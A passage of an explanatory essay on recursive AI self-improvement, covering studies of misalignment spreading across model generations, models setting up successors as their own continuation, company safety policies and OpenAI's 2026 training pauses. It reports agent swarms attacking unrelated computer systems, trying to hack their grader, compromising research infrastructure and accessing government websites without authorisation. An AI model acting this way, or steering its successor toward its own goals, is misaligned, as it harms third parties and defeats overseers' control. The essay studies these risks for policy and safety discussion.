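where *r* is the proportion of flaws that get through. If *r* is 0.8 and each generation adds two new flaws, the number settles at ten. If *r* is 1.1, flaws multiply about 2.6 times over ten generations even if nobody adds any. The misalignment cycle is the case in which *r* is at least 1. Below that, flaws level off, though possibly at a level that is still too high.

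Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that flaws can grow in this way without any sabotage. They started with open models that refused a set of harmful requests. In each round, a copy of the model answered a request that came with a harmless remark, such as "Excellent". They then trained the model, which did not see the remark, to answer as the copy had. The next round used a copy of the updated model.

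On a separate set of harmful requests, the share that one model agreed to help with rose from 31 to 97 per cent, and another model's share rose from 26 to 94 per cent. Their performance on mathematics did not suffer. The effect was stronger in larger models, and it also appeared, more weakly, when a simulated user praised the model for refusing. The models' answers to the training requests were safe at first but became less safe over the rounds, although none of the remarks encouraged this.

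The experiment retrained the same model repeatedly, so it does not show what happens when each generation is more capable than its teacher. The researchers also reported each model's results from the point in training where it scored worst on safety. Carefully selected harmless requests caused the effect, but randomly chosen ones did not. Any developer who ran an ordinary safety benchmark between rounds would have noticed the change. The experiment is good evidence that developers need to check each new generation, but much weaker evidence that developers who did so would miss the problem.

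Other flaws might be harder to see. In "subliminal learning", researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. Reading the training data would not reveal that any trait had been passed on. Researchers dispute how far the effect applies to real training, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, one low-compute method of fine-tuning.

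To commit deliberate sabotage, an AI would need a reason to care what its successor is like. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose how to set up a more capable successor before they retired. Ordinary models left the successor under the operator's control 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained copies to identify with their goals, their preferences or their family of models, using texts that stated no wish to survive or spread. These copies made the successor their own continuation in 43 to 48 per cent of cases. The models were choosing from a list in an imaginary situation, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do with real access to training. But it suggests that a developer could accidentally create such a motive through what it tells a model about the model's identity.

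The best reply to the misalignment cycle is that *r* depends on what developers do. They can keep some training data, tests and reviewers out of reach of the AI they are replacing, and compare the successor with models that have a different history. A misaligned agent would have to fool all of these checks consistently. A successor also may not inherit its predecessor's flaws. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But the reply assumes that people keep control of the independent checks, so it becomes weaker as AI takes over more of the checking. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies expect to remove people from the process entirely between 2027 and 2028.

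### The last alignment work

If people leave the process, the induction no longer removes the need to get one system exactly right. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, calls fully automated alignment research nearly a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over would be "the last bit of alignment work we do". Everything after that would follow from that system and its surroundings, and it would already be settled whether the system was aligned well enough to lead to good successors. Conitzer allows one possible exception, an AI that simulates human beings so faithfully that it is in effect still consulting them, but notes that this is not feasible now and may never be.

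Conitzer doubts that people could do this last piece of work well, because they do not know what they are preparing for. At an October 2026 event held by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes in software to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that ran factories and robots, and others one whose thinking nobody could understand.

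In the last case, even an AI that wanted human guidance might be unable to get it. Conitzer compares this to a family asking its dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. People might also keep a formal veto without really using it. Judges already tend to defer when a simple program labels a defendant high-risk, and people would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouched for its successor.

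Carlsmith gives the best answer. He argues that people can have an AI researcher as good as the best humans without handing everything over to it. Humans can keep evaluating its work, and in principle this could still contribute to safety when the AI is significantly superhuman. The research could run without approval at every step, while people followed it and intervened only when they found a problem.

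Carlsmith also argues that aligning such a researcher is no harder than aligning superintelligence. If people could align superintelligence unaided, they could also align this researcher, which could then help with the remaining work. He accepts that research at the level of top human experts might never solve the problem, however much of it is done, even by way of more capable intermediate systems. In that case people would have to refrain from building superintelligence, or find ways to enhance human researchers first.

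Carlsmith and Conitzer disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Conitzer thinks it is a good idea to get some help from highly capable AI, and limits the argument to the case where people have no further involvement. Carlsmith wants people to stay involved. They disagree about how long people could stay involved and still make a difference. Conitzer stresses that in the last two years leading models have failed in ways that nobody seems to have clearly anticipated, and that people learned of these failures because they were still involved.

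Reviewing each generation's work without pausing the research becomes riskier as the research speeds up. If people take three months to review one generation's work and a new generation arrives every month, three more generations will exist by the time they find a serious flaw, and all three may have inherited it. The developers could return to the last generation they had checked, but only if they were willing to give up three generations of progress and none of the three was capable of stopping them.

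## Whether developers can hold AI at one level on purpose

Developers could avoid falling three generations behind in their checking by not building the next generation until they had finished checking the last. If AI would otherwise pass through the roughly human-level window too fast, they could also stop partway and continue alignment research. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its training for safety reasons, and the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown. But no company has held its most capable AI at one level for as long as the plan might need.

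### When to stop

Carlsmith suggests that if people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, they should use it while AI is in the sweet spot. Stopping earlier would leave most of the research to people, and stopping later would mean working with AI that could disempower humanity. Waiting for the sweet spot could greatly increase the amount of research done. There were about 300 alignment researchers in 2023, and 3,000 agents working nonstop at human speed and quality would do the work of about 13,000, although people would struggle to check it.

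Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives another reason not to stop too early. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He says studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas current models are much better subjects.

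Carlsmith sketches the strategy in five steps. Developers get AI into the sweet spot, or create one by strengthening their safeguards. They keep it there for as long as possible, learn how to get good safety work out of it, do a lot of that work, and hope that things are much better afterwards. He adds that this is a frightening place to stop. Safeguards may be the only thing preventing AI in the sweet spot from disempowering people, and the AI could probably advance capabilities quickly if anyone used it for that. Holding AI at one level also stops the AIs doing the research from improving. If a problem is too hard for them, people have to solve it or let capability rise.

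He also doubts that the amount of restraint available is fixed. An early slowdown might make later ones easier, because people would have practised coordinating and set up some of the necessary infrastructure. And he thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards catastrophe while promising to stop at the last moment, because they might stop too late or not at all, and the race builds momentum. This is a serious problem for the plan, because a developer that intends to slow down only once it reaches the window is making that kind of promise. The best evidence that it would keep its promise would be a record of having stopped before, when doing so required a real sacrifice.

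### What a hold requires

To hold AI inside the window, developers would have to meet four conditions:

- They know that their AI is in the window. Measurements as imprecise as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would not tell them.
- They stop everything that makes their AI more capable, including improvements to existing models and the search for better software as well as large training runs.
- They give the chips and staff that this frees to alignment research.
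- No rival overtakes them.

If developers stop large training runs but continue software research, capability may jump when the hold ends. For example, if they double the efficiency of their software during a year-long hold, their first training run afterwards would achieve as much as a run with twice as many chips would have achieved before. Cotra wanted to avoid this pattern of a stop followed by a jump.

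Rivals limit what one company can do alone. The window stays open only until somebody's AI leaves it, so

time gained by holding alone = length of the hold or lead over the nearest rival, whichever is shorter.

Suppose the window ends at a time horizon of 2,000 hours and the leading developer holds its AI at 500 hours for a year. At the pace of late 2026, its AI would otherwise have left the window in about seven months. If a rival four months behind keeps going, the rival's AI leaves the window after about eleven months, so the year's hold delays the first exit from the window by four months.

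### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy on what to do if AI greatly speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal safety group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

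The table compares these rules with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and with the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI surpasses human research scientists, or brings a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
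| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason | Published risk assessments and safeguards; a slowdown or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could replace any Google team working on AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security, and a review that also covers large-scale internal use |

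OpenAI has made the firmest promise to stop, but its trigger would probably come too late to hold AI at roughly human level. One test is whether an AI surpasses human research scientists, which would already put it beyond that level. The other is whether AI progresses at five times its 2024 speed for several months. If time horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024, they would double every 37 days at that speed, and AI would cross the invented window of 40 to 2,000 hours in about seven months. If "several months" means three, AI would be almost halfway across before the test was met.

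Anthropic's trigger comes much earlier, and METR's estimate suggests that the company had reached or nearly reached it by October 2026. But reaching it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. In August the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Google DeepMind's automation trigger comes closest to defining roughly human-level AI. When a model meets it, the company's plan is to secure the model and review the risks, after which it may go ahead.

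OpenAI has since proposed checks that would come sooner. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies have to make. Under such a rule, each large run would depend on evidence about the latest model, so developers would not first have to agree on whether they had entered the window.

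### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's own agents on computer systems unrelated to their task. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that the swarm also tried to hack the program that graded its work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

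OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company did no reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, except to test its new safeguards. Other research resumed case by case, with safety and alignment work moving first to the more secure systems. On 18 August the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment. This part of the slowdown most resembles what the plan would need, because OpenAI was delaying a big step until it understood the smaller ones.

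On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it restricted Astra to its most secure research systems. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

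These percentages imply that Astra-class models had previously received about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. The company does not say how much of the extra work on other models was alignment research. It concludes that when new controls restrict one use of chips, researchers will find others because the chips are still valuable, and that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what those chips may be used for. A hold that restricts only the most capable models could therefore barely reduce capability research.

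The second pause came in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet OpenAI's release standard because of its unauthorised behaviour. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the two pauses came within three months.

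OpenAI's pause in frontier training lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption on 24 October, more than three weeks after the pause ended. If other developers were holding their AI at one level on condition that OpenAI did the same, they would need to learn of a resumption sooner than that.

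The two pauses partly resolve Carlsmith's doubt about whether anyone would slow down. OpenAI stopped valuable work at short notice, and says its new security requirements brought great cost and delay. But the pauses lasted only about 25 days in total. Even if they had halted all of the company's progress, they would have delayed it by less than a quarter of the time AI takes to double its time horizon.

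The pauses were also easier to end than a hold for alignment research would be. OpenAI stopped because of specific security failures and could resume once it had repaired the systems involved. A company holding AI inside the window might have to stop for months without any such incident, and resume only once it had evidence about alignment that experts might dispute. The pauses also didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that the model had launched and that demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

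### The call to pace the frontier

AI company staff had asked for outside help in slowing down before OpenAI announced its first pause. In a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the United States government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to SmarterX, more than 1,300 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not set a date or a level of capability at which to use it.

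In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

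Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help them do this, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

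According to *AI leaders beg*, which Axios published in December 2026, Amodei's September call had support from Anthropic's main competitors: Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Siddiqui reports that at an OpenAI staff meeting, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include measures to pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to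 believe that nobody could build AI safely.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. That is a reasonable worry about auditing requirements, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It applies less to a speed limit, because a wait only for the strongest models would hold back the leaders most and give others time to catch up.

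The White House had already obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers in an accord signed on 29 September. Amodei says the accord recommends industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could help verify a slowdown, but none of these measures requires a company to slow down or wait before using a new model.

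### What a waiting period would add

The most specific part of Amodei's speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a wait of 60 to 90 days lasts 0.55 to 0.8 of a doubling time. At that rate, AI would take 20 months to cross the hypothetical window of 40 to 2,000 hours. If developers waited five times along the way, and capability did not improve during any wait, the crossing would take 10 to 15 months longer.

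But capability would not stand still, because developers could continue their research with the previous model. In simple terms,

time lost per wait = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model).

If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, a 60-day wait delays the developers' progress by 10 days. If it would make research twice as fast, the delay is 30 days. Five such waits would then delay progress by between 50 and 150 days, not the full 300 days spent waiting.

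A more detailed calculation gives a result in the same range. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of accelerating AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and 14-day waits by 37 days. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, developers would need waits of nearly six months to gain one year.

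A wait may be more valuable as time to check models than as a way to delay superintelligence. Two months would be long enough for the assessments in the earlier example of ten handovers, so developers could decide whether to trust each model before it influenced its successor. These checks would help even if superintelligence arrived almost as soon as it would have without the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The restriction does not cover alignment research, so alignment researchers could start using each such model two weeks before capabilities researchers. But the company would be relying on a model it had barely had time to test.

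Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's offer to slow down hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he needs to stop the car. Even if six more generations of Claude remain once recursive self-improvement takes off, which Häggström considers optimistic, waiting 14 days for each would total only 84 days.

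The effect of a delay depends on which uses of a model it blocks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. For a fixed period after that, they could use the version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that emerge when models work in swarms or on long tasks.

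This scheme would let developers keep training the model while they waited. annawang decided against also blocking training, because developers might then submit fewer versions for testing and because software improvements would build up during the delay. The proposal therefore slows AI's contribution to research but does not hold capability at one level.

The AI Futures Project has considered a stricter rule, under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research. At the pace of late 2026, the time horizons of those models would be 2.5 doublings behind the frontier. When the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours, researchers would have had to use models with a horizon of about five hours. This rule would slow recursive self-improvement much more, but alignment research would lose the same help unless it were exempt.

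Willison (2026) quotes another proposal from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who does not himself want a slowdown. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard says the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But a competitor could use the top model to build a better one, so the frontier might still advance as companies overtook one another.

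### Whether rivals would stop too

Fortune (2026) reports that the agreement Anthropic wants before it pauses would have to include companies in several countries. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this an extremely complex form of arms control. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Musk would never agree to one. Musk's support for the September call is some evidence against that prediction, although backing a call is much easier than stopping a training run.

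How much international agreement matters depends on how long the research would take. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries to then negotiate a joint slowdown. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

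Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China, such as chip controls. But he thinks the safety standards Anthropic wants others to match are still far from adequate, and that Anthropic's effort to lead encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence too.

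The American lead is long enough for a wait of a few months, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each country could use the hotline to warn the other of an accident, but it would not oblige either to slow down.
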